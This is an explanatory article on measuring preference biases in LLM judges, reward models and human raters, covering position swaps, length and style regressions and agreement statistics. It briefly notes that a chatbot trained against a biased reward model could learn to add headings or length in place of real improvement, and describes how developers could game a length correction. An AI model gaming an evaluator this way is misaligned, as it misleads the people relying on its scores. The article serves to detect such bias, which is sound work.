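# Detecting Systematic Preference Biases in LLM Judges and Human Raters

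## LLM judges, human raters and the preferences they can show

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) prompted to grade text. LLMs are the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The judge receives one answer or two competing answers, usually from other models, and returns a score or a choice. A human rater is a person who does the same work. Developers rely on both because many chatbot requests, such as those for a travel post or advice, have no answer key that a program could use to check the result.

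LLM judges and human raters can both have consistent preferences. Some tend to pick the longer answer, the one with headings, or the one they see first. Such a tendency is a preference bias when it goes beyond what the stated criteria justify. A single verdict rarely reveals it, because a judge that favours headings will often choose a good answer that has them and call it well organised, which may be correct. The pattern becomes visible only over many verdicts, or when someone deliberately changes the text to see whether the verdict changes.

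### Choosing, scoring and rewarding

In a pairwise comparison, the evaluator sees one question with two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) includes a judge prompt for this format. Its instructions are to be impartial, to weigh qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, and to disregard the order of the answers, their length and the assistants' names. The model writes a short explanation and then gives its verdict as a fixed code, either A, B, or C for a tie. In one case from the paper, a user asks for three examples of how bond purchases by the US Federal Reserve affect daily life. Assistant A says three times that the money supply will increase, while Assistant B explains the effects on interest rates, inflation and employment. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, called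 A's answer repetitive and preferred B's.

Absolute scoring means rating one answer at a time with a number, say from 1 to 10. It scales better than pairwise comparison, since ten models make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950. But Zheng and colleagues warn that single scores can miss small differences between two answers and may shift when the judge model changes. Either format can include a reference solution, which matters most when a question has a right answer. When GPT-4 judged pairs of answers to ten maths questions, each pair in both orders, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 cases. When the prompt included a solution GPT-4 had worked out beforehand, it did so in 3.

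A reward model is typically an LLM that outputs a single numerical score instead of text, so it writes no explanation (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026, *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*). Developers collect pairs of answers in which an evaluator has preferred one, then adjust the model until the preferred answers tend to get the higher scores. Next they train a chatbot to produce answers that score well. The evaluators' tastes can therefore reach the chatbot through the reward model without anyone having written them down. Lukassen and colleagues studied a newer, related format, the typed decision model, which returns a probability for each permitted option (for instance, 0.7 for answer A and 0.3 for answer B) and no text.

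### How MT-Bench made LLM judges common

The practice spread after 2023, in large part because of MT-Bench. Zheng and colleagues wrote 80 two-turn questions, ten in each of eight categories from role-play to coding, and collected answers from six models. LLM judges and 58 people, most of them graduate students, compared the answers. On the first turn, GPT-4 agreed with the human raters in 85 per cent of the cases where both named a winner, while the humans agreed with one another in 81 per cent. These results suggested that a model could replace a human rater at much lower cost.

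Those figures leave out ties and verdicts that changed with the order of the answers. Including them lowered agreement to 66 per cent between GPT-4 and the humans and 63 per cent among the humans, where guessing would give 33 per cent. Agreement also ranged from about 70 per cent when the models being compared were closely matched to nearly 100 per cent when they were very unequal. Agreement is a poor test for bias in any case, because two evaluators who both prefer long answers will often agree.

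### Where verdicts go

The best-known use is the public leaderboard. On the website Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a question, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for one, and the site then reveals their names. According to Arena's *How It Works*, the company passes some of this feedback to developers and has also helped them test models before release, so the same kind of vote is used for both ranking and product testing. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that since October 2026 an LLM judge has decided whether an AI agent's command-line calls failed, and those decisions feed one of the site's scores. The second large use is model training, either through reward models or with judges directly. In research review, people and increasingly models score papers and proposals, and the scores affect publication or funding.

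A small bias matters in all these places because people add up the verdicts, which mostly cancels chance errors but not bias. The sampling error of a win rate near one half is about half a percentage point with 10,000 votes and a twentieth of a point with a million. A two-point bias towards longer answers is still two points after a million votes, and the small sampling error makes it look like a very precise finding.

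Training adds a further problem because it uses the score, which can change even when the winner doesn't. Lukassen and colleagues gave typed decision models pairs of answers and then changed something irrelevant, such as the order of the answers, or added an invented citation. In four of their tests, the median model kept its verdict but shifted its probability by more than 0.10 on 19 to 24 per cent of the prompts. These shifts would not appear on a leaderboard that counts wins. But a chatbot in training would receive a slightly higher score each time it used the favoured feature, so it might learn to add headings, for example, because that is easier than improving an argument.

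### Content, style, presentation and novelty

A content preference is a tendency to favour answers because of what they say. Suppose a user asks how to get rid of a wasp nest under the roof. One answer says to keep away and call pest control. The other says to wait until dark, cover up, spray the entrance and leave quickly. Both are defensible, but a rater who consistently chooses the cautious answer, whatever the question, has a content preference. Such preferences typically concern refusals, warnings and concrete steps.

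Style preferences concern how an answer is written, including its tone, confidence and length. In an example about length from Zheng and colleagues, two answers explain the central dogma of molecular biology (DNA is transcribed into RNA, which is translated into protein) in the same words, except that one lists the two processes twice, first in rephrased form. As judges, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 chose the longer answer and praised its detail, while GPT-4 identified the repetition and chose the shorter one.

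An evaluator has a presentation preference if it keeps choosing one layout over another when the content is the same. For example, it might consistently prefer an answer that lists debt, bad harvests and unfair taxes as causes of the French Revolution in bullet points under bold headings to one that gives the same causes in a paragraph. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) built test pairs this way, with identical content once in Markdown, the code that produces headings and bullets, and once in plain prose.

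Novelty preferences come up mainly in the review of research. For example, two proposals for forecasting hospital admissions might have the same expected accuracy and cost, but one introduces a new neural network and the other fits an ordinary regression to better data. A reviewer who regularly scores the first higher, under criteria that do not ask for originality, shows a novelty preference, and one who regularly scores the second higher shows a familiarity preference.

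Real answers combine these features. The wasp answer with concrete steps will probably be longer than the cautious one, and it may well be a numbered list. A rater who picks it could be responding to the steps, the length or the numbering. Length is a possible confounder here, meaning something that affects both the feature under study and the verdict and so distorts the link between them. Much of the work in detecting preferences is separating the effects of such features.

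### Win rates, odds and the Bradley–Terry model

A win rate is the share of comparisons that a model or an answer wins. Some studies drop ties and others count them as half a win, so two published win rates may not be comparable. Odds are the number of wins per loss, so a win rate of 60 per cent means odds of 1.5 and a win rate of 50 per cent means odds of 1. Statisticians usually work with the logarithm of the odds because they can add separate influences on a verdict on that scale.

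The Bradley–Terry model builds on this. It gives every competitor a single number, its strength. If A has strength a and B has strength b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

The right-hand side is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal strengths give A a 50 per cent chance of winning, a lead of 1 gives 73 per cent and a lead of 2 gives 88 per cent. The log-odds that A wins are a − b. Zermelo introduced the model in 1929, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) recounts. In practice, analysts use the model to find the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable.

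Arena turns its votes into ratings in this way. On 18 November 2026, the text leaderboard of Arena (2026) covered 422 models and 9,191,536 votes. The first model had 1,526 points, the second 1,521 and the fifteenth 1,491. On the chess-style scale usually used for such ratings, a 400-point lead corresponds to odds of ten to one, so the first model should beat the second in 50.7 per cent of decisive votes and the fifteenth in 55 per cent. A voter bias that raised a model's win rate against equally rated models from 50 to 55 per cent would therefore equal the gap between fifteenth place and first.

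*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) names two of the statistical model's conditions. The comparisons must come from an unbiased sampling process, and strength must be transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, A should beat C. Because of transitivity, Arena doesn't have to compare all 88,831 possible pairs of its 422 models. Neither condition concerns the reasons for a vote. If voters like bullet points, models that write bullet points will get higher strengths, and the statistical model will still fit the votes well.

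Reward models are commonly trained with the same formula, using the scores of two answers in place of the strengths of two models. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) describes this use as less straightforward than ranking chatbots. A likely reason is that a leaderboard compares a fixed set of models repeatedly, while a reward model has to score answers that no rater has compared.

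### Position bias and the position swap

Position bias is a preference for an answer because of where it appears. Zheng and colleagues show it with two answers about business etiquette in Japan, which GPT-4 compared under a prompt that told it to disregard their order. When GPT-3.5's answer came first, GPT-4 preferred it as more detailed and mentioned its advice on dress and language. When the order was reversed, GPT-4 chose the other answer as more detailed.

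"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" measured position bias by having GPT-3.5 answer each MT-Bench question twice, which produced pairs of very similar quality, and showing judges every pair in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders in 65 per cent of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46 per cent and Claude-v1 in only 24 per cent. Nearly all the inconsistent verdicts favoured whichever answer came first. Renaming the assistants raised Claude-v1's consistency to 56 per cent, so part of its apparent preference for the first position was a preference for the name "Assistant A".

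Human raters can also show position bias. In March 2026 Arena began turning some ordinary one-model chats into two-model contests, and found that voters in them favoured the answer on the left. It corrected for this by adding a position term to its Bradley–Terry fit. If A and B have strengths a and b, and the favoured position adds a bonus p, the log-odds that A wins are a − b + p when A is in that position and a − b − p when B is.

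The position swap uses this change of sign by showing the same pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. If A is moderately better, with a − b = 0.4, and p is also 0.4, A wins 69 per cent of the time in the favoured place and 50 per cent in the other. The average is 59.5 per cent, almost the 60 per cent that A would get from a judge without position bias. An evaluation that always put A in the favoured place would report 69 per cent. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) used such a fixed order in its judging and acknowledges that any position preference could have shifted its absolute win rates.

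Zheng and colleagues used a strict version of the swap, in which an answer wins only if the judge prefers it in both orders and anything else is a tie. For large evaluations, they suggest randomizing the order instead, which needs only one judgment per pair. The strict version needs two, and *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) points out that the second is required even for pairs whose verdict stays the same. The swap may also not be the cause of a changed verdict, because a judge may give different verdicts on the same prompt. Lukassen and colleagues therefore sent their original prompts twice and subtracted the changes that occurred without a swap.

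By that measure, position bias has nearly vanished from recent LLM judges. The five 2026 judges in their study changed at most 6 verdicts per 100 beyond chance, compared with 37 and 21 for two 2024 judges. All eight typed decision models still had the bias. Soumik also calls it negligible in five somewhat older judges, but tested them on pairs of identical answers and allowed ties. That test is easy to pass. Judges from 2023 also declared ties on identical answers, yet they failed badly on answers that were merely similar. In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) found from more than 150,000 evaluations by 15 judges that position bias depends strongly on the gap in quality between the answers.

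Position bias also depends on the judge. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) audited 21 judges and measured how far the first position's win rate was from 50%. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19.2 for the small model Qwen 3 8B. On a set of text summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) counted 908 comparisons in which Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict changed with the order. In 794 of them it chose whichever summary came second, and in one it chose whichever came first. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 such comparisons and only a slight lean toward one position. Skipping the order swap is risky with a new judge or with answers of nearly equal quality.

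### Ways to detect the other preferences

Position preferences are easy to test because an experimenter can swap two answers without changing their text. Length, tone and headings move with the answer, so swapping doesn't isolate preferences for them. Researchers can instead use recorded choices, such as the 100,000 votes in the dataset of *Chatbot Arena* (2024), to estimate how much each feature adds to the odds of winning or to search for features they hadn't thought to list. A more direct test is a controlled rewrite, which changes one feature of an answer while trying to keep the rest the same. To test for preferences about authorship, researchers hide the names (blinding) or attach a different name to the same text. They can also have several judges evaluate the same set of authors (a crossed panel), which helps to separate a judge's preference for its own output from the real quality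 of that output. Other researchers read the reasons that judges give or inspect a model's activations, the numbers inside it as it reaches a verdict. Much of the evidence on preferences about novelty comes from field studies of how reviewers scored actual papers and grant proposals.

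## When a preference counts as a bias, and what verdicts alone can show

An answer's position on the screen doesn't affect its quality, so any preference for a position is a bias. Preferences for length, tone and layout are harder to classify, because a longer or better organised answer can be more useful. If answers with headings win more often, an evaluator still has to decide what makes an answer good, and then whether the pattern could be due to chance.

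### A simple model of a verdict

Suppose an evaluator scores one answer. A simple model of the score has four parts:

score = quality + w × feature + leniency + noise

The feature is a measurable surface property of the text, such as its length in hundreds of words. The weight w is what the evaluator adds to the score for that feature, beyond anything the feature contributes to quality. Leniency is how generously the evaluator scores in general, and noise is the variation from one reading to the next. An evaluator has a preference bias when w is not zero, and w can differ for every feature.

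In a pairwise comparison leniency cancels, because both answers receive it:

log-odds that A wins = (quality of A − quality of B) + w × (feature of A − feature of B)

This is the Bradley–Terry model with one more term, in the same place as the position bonus. The formula gives a probability rather than a certain winner because of noise. If two answers are equally good but A is 200 words longer, and w is 0.2 per hundred words, A wins 60 per cent of the time.

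Leniency does its damage when people read scores as absolute. Take a judge that marks answers right or wrong. It accepts a share q1 of the right answers and rejects a share q0 of the wrong ones. If the true share of right answers is θ, then by the formula in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) the judge will report

p = θ × q1 + (1 − θ) × (1 − q0)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of a judge that rejects 10 per cent of right answers and accepts 30 per cent of wrong ones. A chatbot that is never right would score 30 per cent, and one that is always right would score 90 per cent. Two chatbots whose true accuracy differs by ten points would score six points apart, still in the correct order.

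The ranking of the two chatbots is reliable only if the judge makes the same errors on both. If it accepts wrong answers more readily when they are long, and one chatbot writes long answers, the ranking can reverse. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) takes from epidemiology the general rule that a comparison between two groups is off by the difference between their signed errors. A signed error is positive when the score is too high and negative when it is too low. The judge's overall accuracy does not determine that difference.

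Researchers can invert the formula to recover θ, using error rates from a human-labelled sample. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) tested this with labels for a tenth of the data. In the worst settings, the confidence intervals around the uncorrected win rates never contained the true win rate. Direct inversion corrected the bias but gave intervals too wide to be useful, while newer estimators did better.

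### Why longer answers might win

Suppose the longer answer wins 60 per cent of comparisons. This could happen even if no rater cares about length. Stronger chatbots may write answers that are both more accurate and longer, so raters who look only at accuracy will pick the longer answer more often. Accuracy is then a confounder, and comparing equally accurate answers controls for it.

The content that makes an answer better can also make it longer. Suppose a user asks how to reset a router, and only one of two answers says to hold the button down for ten seconds. That answer is better, and one sentence longer as a result. An analyst who compares only answers of equal length will remove this advantage from the comparison, which is the main risk in regressions that adjust for length.

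Or the raters may prefer long answers, even when the extra length is padding. Each of these explanations is consistent with the same 60 per cent. Soumik separated them by padding some answers with filler and cutting others short to make new pairs, so that length and completeness no longer always went together.

Another approach is to ask whether an LLM judge rewards length more than people do. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) illustrates this with simulated scores for requests written by language learners. Polite requests contain extra material such as reasons, so length is partly a sign of quality. For every additional 9.5 words, the LLM scores rose by 0.23 points relative to human scores. The simulation had this effect built in, but none of the earlier checks, including agreement, had revealed it.

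A lack of correlation between length and winning is also ambiguous. In *Reliability without Validity*, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. This suggests that length did not affect their verdicts, but a judge that favors longer answers would also produce a correlation near zero if the longer answers in the set happened to be worse. The study limits the finding to the one judging prompt it used.

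### Correct answers, experts, users or a rubric

The model of a verdict has a term for quality, which someone has to define. This is easy when questions have correct answers, because a judge is then biased if some feature leads it to pick wrong answers over right ones. *Correct Looks Better*, by Remeli and Hardt, applied this standard to five benchmarks with known answers. LLM judges compared the answers of 10 to 27 chatbots in pairs, and the researchers checked the resulting Bradley–Terry ranking against a ranking by accuracy. On four of the benchmarks, only 6 to 9 per cent of the pairs of chatbots were in the wrong order. This is good evidence for judges on exam-like questions, but it is of little use for assessing judges of travel posts, which have no accuracy ranking to compare with.

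Expert judgment can also serve as the standard for work that a program can't check. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) tested LLM graders on proofs for USA Math Olympiad problems, giving them a grading scheme, a verified solution and a sample evaluation. Two of the three graders, o3-mini and Claude 3.7, often gave points for unjustified steps, and their scores were up to 22 times as high as those of human graders. Under this standard, bias means departing from the experts' judgment, so a preference that the experts share counts as quality.

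A public leaderboard uses ordinary users' taste as its standard. If most visitors like headings, headings count as good, and an LLM judge is biased only if it favors them more or less than the visitors do. The visitors themselves cannot be biased under this standard. This may be acceptable for a company that wants a popular chatbot, but it is less acceptable for a hospital that needs correct dosages.

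With a written rubric, the criteria are explicit, and bias is whatever part of the verdict they don't account for. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) measures how much of a judge's overall verdict its rubric scores explain. If they leave much of it unexplained, the judge has departed from its own rubric, although this could be noise as well as bias. The rubric is the natural standard for a preference bias, since that term refers to the stated criteria. But rubrics are often vague, and a word like "helpful" could cover almost any layout.

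The choice of standard can change which judges rank well. In *Reliability without Validity*, Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 judges on MT-Bench, where the standard was human preference, but twentieth on JudgeBench, where the labels record objective correctness. MiniMax M2.7 rose from seventeenth on MT-Bench to fifth on JudgeBench.

### Is formatting part of quality?

Someone might object that a judge who prefers formatted answers is right to do so. A numbered list of router steps is easier to follow than a paragraph, especially for someone who keeps looking up at the router. On this view, w is zero, and the researcher was wrong to leave formatting out of quality.

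The objection is strong against studies that decide by definition which preferences are biases. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) defines scoring bias as a systematic difference in scores between two texts that differ only in surface attributes irrelevant to meaning. This definition works well for one of the paper's test changes, a sentence telling the judge that the answer "has been carefully revised", because no reader benefits from that sentence. It works less well for headings, which also leave the meaning unchanged but can affect how quickly a reader finds it.

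An experiment could show whether formatting helps readers with a given kind of task. Researchers would randomly assign readers to one of two layouts of the same content and measure how long they take to find a fact or how many steps they get wrong. If the formatted version doesn't help, a preference for it is hard to justify as a preference for usefulness, even if readers say they like it. If it does help, the preference may still be too large. The preference should also vary with the task, since headings that help in a repair guide would be out of place in a letter of condolence. A judge that adds the same bonus for headings in both is not responding to usefulness. Asking people which layout they prefer is cheaper, but it only measures their taste.

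Appearance can also be a sign of quality without being part of it. In 60 per cent of the pairs that Remeli and Hardt studied, both answers were right or both were wrong, and the judges relied on superficial cues. The chatbot ranking from those pairs still had a correlation of 0.68 with the ranking by accuracy, compared with about 0.8 for all pairs. The more accurate chatbots probably also wrote better-looking answers. This confounding happens to help the judge, but it would stop helping if a developer trained a chatbot to write better-looking answers without making it more accurate.

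### What agreement rates hide

Developers usually validate an LLM judge by counting how often it agrees with people. Suppose two judges each compare 1,000 pairs of answers, where one answer in each pair is longer than the other. People preferred the longer answer in half of the pairs.

| | Even-handed judge | Length-biased judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with people | 800 | 800 |
| Picks the longer answer against people's choice | 100 | 180 |
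| Picks the shorter answer against people's choice | 100 | 20 |
| Win rate of the longer answers | 50% | 66% |

Both judges have an agreement rate of 80 per cent, but the second adds 16 points to the longer answers' win rate. Sorting the disagreements by direction makes the bias easy to see. If the disagreements were unrelated to length, about 100 of the 200 would favour the longer answer, give or take 14. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) uses a similar measure, accuracy on pairs where the longer answer is right minus accuracy on pairs where the shorter one is. The even-handed judge scores zero and the biased one scores 32 points (96 per cent minus 64).

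Many guides recommend Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for luck. If p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement that two evaluators would reach by chance, given how often each uses each verdict, then

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It is good at exposing leniency. In *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, AICET, a centre at the National University of Singapore, tested 14 LLMs on checking feedback for errors. They accepted over 96 per cent of the valid feedback but caught less than 25 per cent of the invalid. If nine out of ten items are valid, a judge with rates of 96 and 25 per cent agrees with people 89 per cent of the time, but its kappa is only 0.25.

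Kappa doesn't distinguish the two judges in the table. Chance agreement is 50 per cent for both, so both have a kappa of 0.6. If people had preferred the longer answer in 400 pairs instead of 500, with the same disagreements, the biased judge would have the higher kappa, 0.61 compared with 0.58. Kappa measures how often a judge disagrees with people, adjusted for chance, but doesn't measure what the disputed answers have in common.

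Published kappas also need some care. *Reliability without Validity* reports that 85 per cent agreement on MT-Bench corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48 and attributes the drop to chance agreement. But at the paper's own chance rate of one third, 85 per cent agreement would give a kappa of 0.78. Ties probably explain the rest of the drop, because the 85 per cent excludes comparisons that people called a tie, while the kappa probably includes them. Zheng and colleagues found 66 per cent agreement with ties included, which would give a kappa of 0.49.

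Repeating the test does not help detect bias either, because a judge that always picks the first answer would be perfectly consistent. Qwen 3 8B was among the most repeatable judges despite its position bias, with a test–retest reliability of 0.992 out of 1.

### How many verdicts it takes

With 50 decisive pairs (pairs without a tie), the margin of error on a win rate is about 14 percentage points. If the longer answer wins 60 per cent of them, its true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46 to 74 per cent. A test this small can detect only very large biases.

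To plan a larger test, researchers choose how often they are willing to raise a false alarm, usually 5 per cent of the time, and how often they want to catch a real effect, usually 80 per cent. The number of decisive pairs needed to tell a win rate of 55 per cent from 50 is then

n = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / 0.05)² ≈ 780

The 1.96 comes from the two-sided 5 per cent test and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. Detecting a bias half as large, 2.5 points, takes roughly four times as many decisive pairs, about 3,100. If a third of comparisons end in ties, getting 780 decisive pairs takes 1,170 comparisons.

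The formula assumes that the verdicts are independent, which they often aren't. Verdicts on answers to the same question tend to agree, because some questions suit long answers. With a correlation of only 0.1 within questions, 780 verdicts, ten on each of 78 questions, contain about as much information as 410 independent ones.

Researchers also tend to test many features at once. If they test 20 features that have no effect, on average one will still appear significant at the 5 per cent level. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 per cent. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so with 20 tests each p-value (the probability of a pattern at least this strong if the feature has no effect) must be below 0.0025. At that threshold, distinguishing 55 per cent from 50 per cent takes about 1,490 pairs.

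Holm's version is a little less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next smallest with 0.05/19 and so on, and stops at the first one that fails. Soumik used it on tests of whether changes to the judging method improved agreement. A gain of 7.3 points for Claude Sonnet 4 (p = 0.0009) remained significant after the correction. A gain of 4.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash (p = 0.004) did not, though it would easily have passed as a single test. No correction helps if researchers try 20 features and count only the two they report. Testing those two on a second set of verdicts that nobody has searched yet is a better safeguard.

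### Estimating quality and bias together

*Quantifying Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, presents a framework for fitting a model of a verdict to data. Teams normally check a judge before using it to compare chatbots, but the framework does both in one analysis. *Skewed Score*, an earlier version from the UK AI Security Institute (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), illustrates it with an imaginary researcher, Florence, who grades 100 answers from 1 to 10 and has an LLM judge grade them as well.

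The method assumes that every grade reflects a position on a hidden continuous scale, with cutpoints that separate a 5 from a 6 and a 6 from a 7. The cutpoints need not be evenly spaced, as going from 5 to 6 may take more than going from 9 to 10. The position on the scale is a sum of terms, one for the grader and one for the chatbot that wrote the answer. A single fit then estimates both how much harsher the judge is than Florence and which chatbot is better. Further terms can capture whether a grader favours a particular chatbot or treats certain questions differently. For pairwise verdicts, the formula is close to the one at the start of this section:

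log-odds that the first answer wins = gap between the two chatbots + grader's lean towards the first answer + grader's slope × difference in length

Each grader has its own slope, so Florence can see whether the judge rewards length more than she does. The analysis is Bayesian, so it returns a range of plausible values for every term, with their probabilities.

The fit can also show why graders disagree. In one simulation, Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure like kappa that also handles several raters and numerical scales, was below zero, which normally suggests serious disagreement. But the fit showed that the humans consistently gave higher scores than the LLM judges. When Dubois and colleagues subtracted each grader's average lean toward high or low scores and recalculated, alpha rose substantially, which showed that most of the disagreement came from differences in leniency.

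All the examples use simulated data, so they demonstrate the method but provide no evidence about real judges. The method can't show whether a slope for length is a bias or a reward for thoroughness, unless Florence's own slope is the standard. It also estimates only the features someone has put into the formula. The paper's suggestion to treat effects as negligible if they fall within a band around zero needs particular caution. It mentions ±0.18 in log-odds as a common choice, but between two otherwise equal chatbots, 0.18 means a win rate of 54.5 per cent, which is far from negligible on a leaderboard as close as Arena's.

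### Google's guidance on auditing judges

In October 2026 Google published simpler advice for companies that use LLM judges, which Lagonsin (2026) describes in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*. It advises them to first run the judge several times on the same output, because large swings in the score suggest an ambiguous rubric. They should then compare the judge with human experts using a chance-corrected measure, to expose leniency. Google's separate course for web developers, Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge*, sets a target kappa of at least 0.61.

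These two steps would catch an erratic judge or a very lenient one. But the length-biased judge from the table could easily pass them, since it would reach a kappa of 0.62 with just ten fewer disagreements. A company would also have to count the disagreements by direction for each feature it worries about, and run a position swap. *Reliability without Validity* does include the swap in its checklist, and recommends it especially when a judge is highly repeatable.

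Google's third step is to use several judges. One form gives each judge a single criterion, such as factual accuracy or tone, so that polished writing is less likely to raise the score for accuracy. This also makes bias easier to spot, because the rubric cannot justify an accuracy score that still goes up when only the layout changes. The other form has at least two different models score the same output and compares the results. This helps only if the models have different preferences. Podkopaev (2026), in *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?*, recommends giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated. Judges can share a preference as well as an opinion about quality. When *CARE* (2026) split the judges' scores on a set of peer-review data into a quality component and other shared components, one of the other components had a correlation of 0.49 with text length.

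## Regression on recorded verdicts: length, formatting and tone

Researchers can look for preferences in verdicts that a leaderboard has already collected. They choose a feature such as length, measure it in every answer and add it to the Bradley–Terry model behind the ratings. The feature's coefficient measures how strongly it is associated with winning when the two competing models are equally strong. Adding the feature also changes the ratings, because wins that the regression attributes to length no longer raise a model's rating.

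### AlpacaEval and answers of equal length

AlpacaEval, a popular test of chatbots in 2024, consists of 805 instructions. A judge built on GPT-4 Turbo compares the chatbot's answer to each instruction with a baseline answer, also written by GPT-4 Turbo. The judge gives a probability that the chatbot's answer is better, and the average of these probabilities is the chatbot's win rate.

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that a developer could raise that win rate just by asking for longer answers. (This is Yann Dubois, not the Dubois of *Skewed Score*.) GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own ordinary answers was 64.3 per cent when they told it to give as much detail as possible and 22.9 per cent when they told it to be concise.

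Their correction is a regression with three parts:

log-odds that the chatbot wins = strength gap + φ × tanh(d / s) + instruction effect

Here d is how much longer the chatbot's answer is than the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of that difference. The function tanh levels off at 1 and −1, so a huge difference in length counts for little more than a large one. The weight φ measures the effect of length and is estimated separately for each chatbot. The instruction effect accounts for the baseline being better at some instructions than at others.

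Dubois and colleagues then set d to zero for every instruction and averaged the predicted probabilities. The result estimates how often the chatbot would win if its answers were the same length as the baseline's. They treat length as a mediator, a step between cause and effect. A chatbot influences the verdict directly, through the quality of its answers, and indirectly, through their length. Setting d to zero keeps the direct influence and removes the indirect one, if the regression has separated them correctly.

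After the correction, the concise and detailed versions of GPT-4 Turbo scored 41.9 and 51.6 per cent, much closer together than before. An older GPT-4, whose answers were just over half as long as the baseline's, moved up 20 places. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models.

That last improvement is uncertain, since its p-value was 0.07. Arena's ranking had no correction for length at the time, so it included any preference voters had for long answers. Removing the effect of length from the judge's verdicts would still bring the two rankings closer if those verdicts favored length more than the voters did. Some developers may also have tuned their models to do well on AlpacaEval. Dubois and colleagues found that open models trained on preferences fell furthest in the ranking, which is consistent with such tuning.

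Developers could also exploit the correction by cutting every weak answer to a few characters and leaving unchanged the strong ones that are about as long as the baseline's. Length and quality would then vary together, so the regression could not separate their effects on the judge's verdicts. It would attribute the losses to shortness and predict a high win rate at equal length. With GPT-4's answers, this produced a win rate of 3.7 per cent before the correction and 25.9 per cent after it. Penalising large values of φ reduced the corrected figure to 12.2 per cent.

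### Style control in Chatbot Arena

*Does style matter?* (August 2024), by LMSYS, the research group that then ran Chatbot Arena, applied the same idea to human votes.

The calculation starts from a table with one row per vote and one column per model. In each row, the model on the left gets a 1, the model on the right a −1 and every other model a 0. A logistic regression of the outcomes on these columns gives the usual Bradley–Terry strengths. LMSYS added four columns for style: the differences in length, headers, bold text and lists. It measured length in tokens, the words and word fragments that models process. Each difference between answers A and B has the form

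normalise((A − B) / (A + B))

Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative. A 20-token gap becomes 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens. The regression estimates the models' strengths and the four style coefficients together, and LMSYS then ranks the models by strength alone.

Length mattered most, with a coefficient of 0.249. The coefficients for lists, headers and bold text were 0.031, 0.024 and 0.019. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111. Answers with lists tend to be longer, so this higher coefficient included much of the effect of length.

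Several small models dropped, including GPT-4o mini, which fell from sixth place to eleventh, and Grok-2 mini, which fell from sixth to eighteenth. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from sixth to fourth and Claude 3 Opus from sixteenth to tenth. On a subset of hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to a tie for first. LMSYS also lists Llama 3.1 405B among the models that rose substantially, but by its own figures that model stayed sixth overall and gained one place on hard prompts.

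A small coefficient can still have a large effect on a particular model's rating, because the effect also depends on how much the model differs from its rivals on that feature. Controlling only for length moved Claude 3 Opus up two places, and controlling only for formatting moved it up eight, probably because it used much less formatting than its rivals.

### Tone and emoji

In April 2025 Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, extended the regression to tone. They had Gemini 2.0 Flash classify the chatbot's tone in each conversation into one of five categories, from very negative to very positive, and they also counted emoji. The second column below shows the results when they left length and formatting out of the regression.

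| Feature | All features | Tone and emoji only |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.2381 | – |
| Headers | 0.0290 | – |
| Lists | 0.0201 | – |
| Bold text | 0.0135 | – |
| Emoji | −0.0039 | −0.0048 |
| Very positive tone | 0.0285 | 0.0419 |
| Positive tone | 0.0146 | 0.0262 |
| Neutral tone | −0.0258 | −0.0463 |
| Negative tone | −0.0428 | −0.0516 |
| Very negative tone | −0.0034 | 0.0008 |

Friendly answers did better than neutral ones, and emoji made almost no difference. About a third of the apparent advantage of a very positive tone disappeared when the regression controlled for length and formatting.

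The effects of tone look much larger in the raw win rates, where very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 per cent of the time. But these rates don't control for which models wrote the answers, and Chen and colleagues observe that recent models seem more expressive than their predecessors. If recent models are also better, cheerful answers would win more often even if nobody cared about tone. Very negative answers beat merely negative ones 65 per cent of the time, perhaps because some users ask a chatbot to insult them for fun and are disappointed when it holds back. A single coefficient for each tone averages these requests together with all the others.

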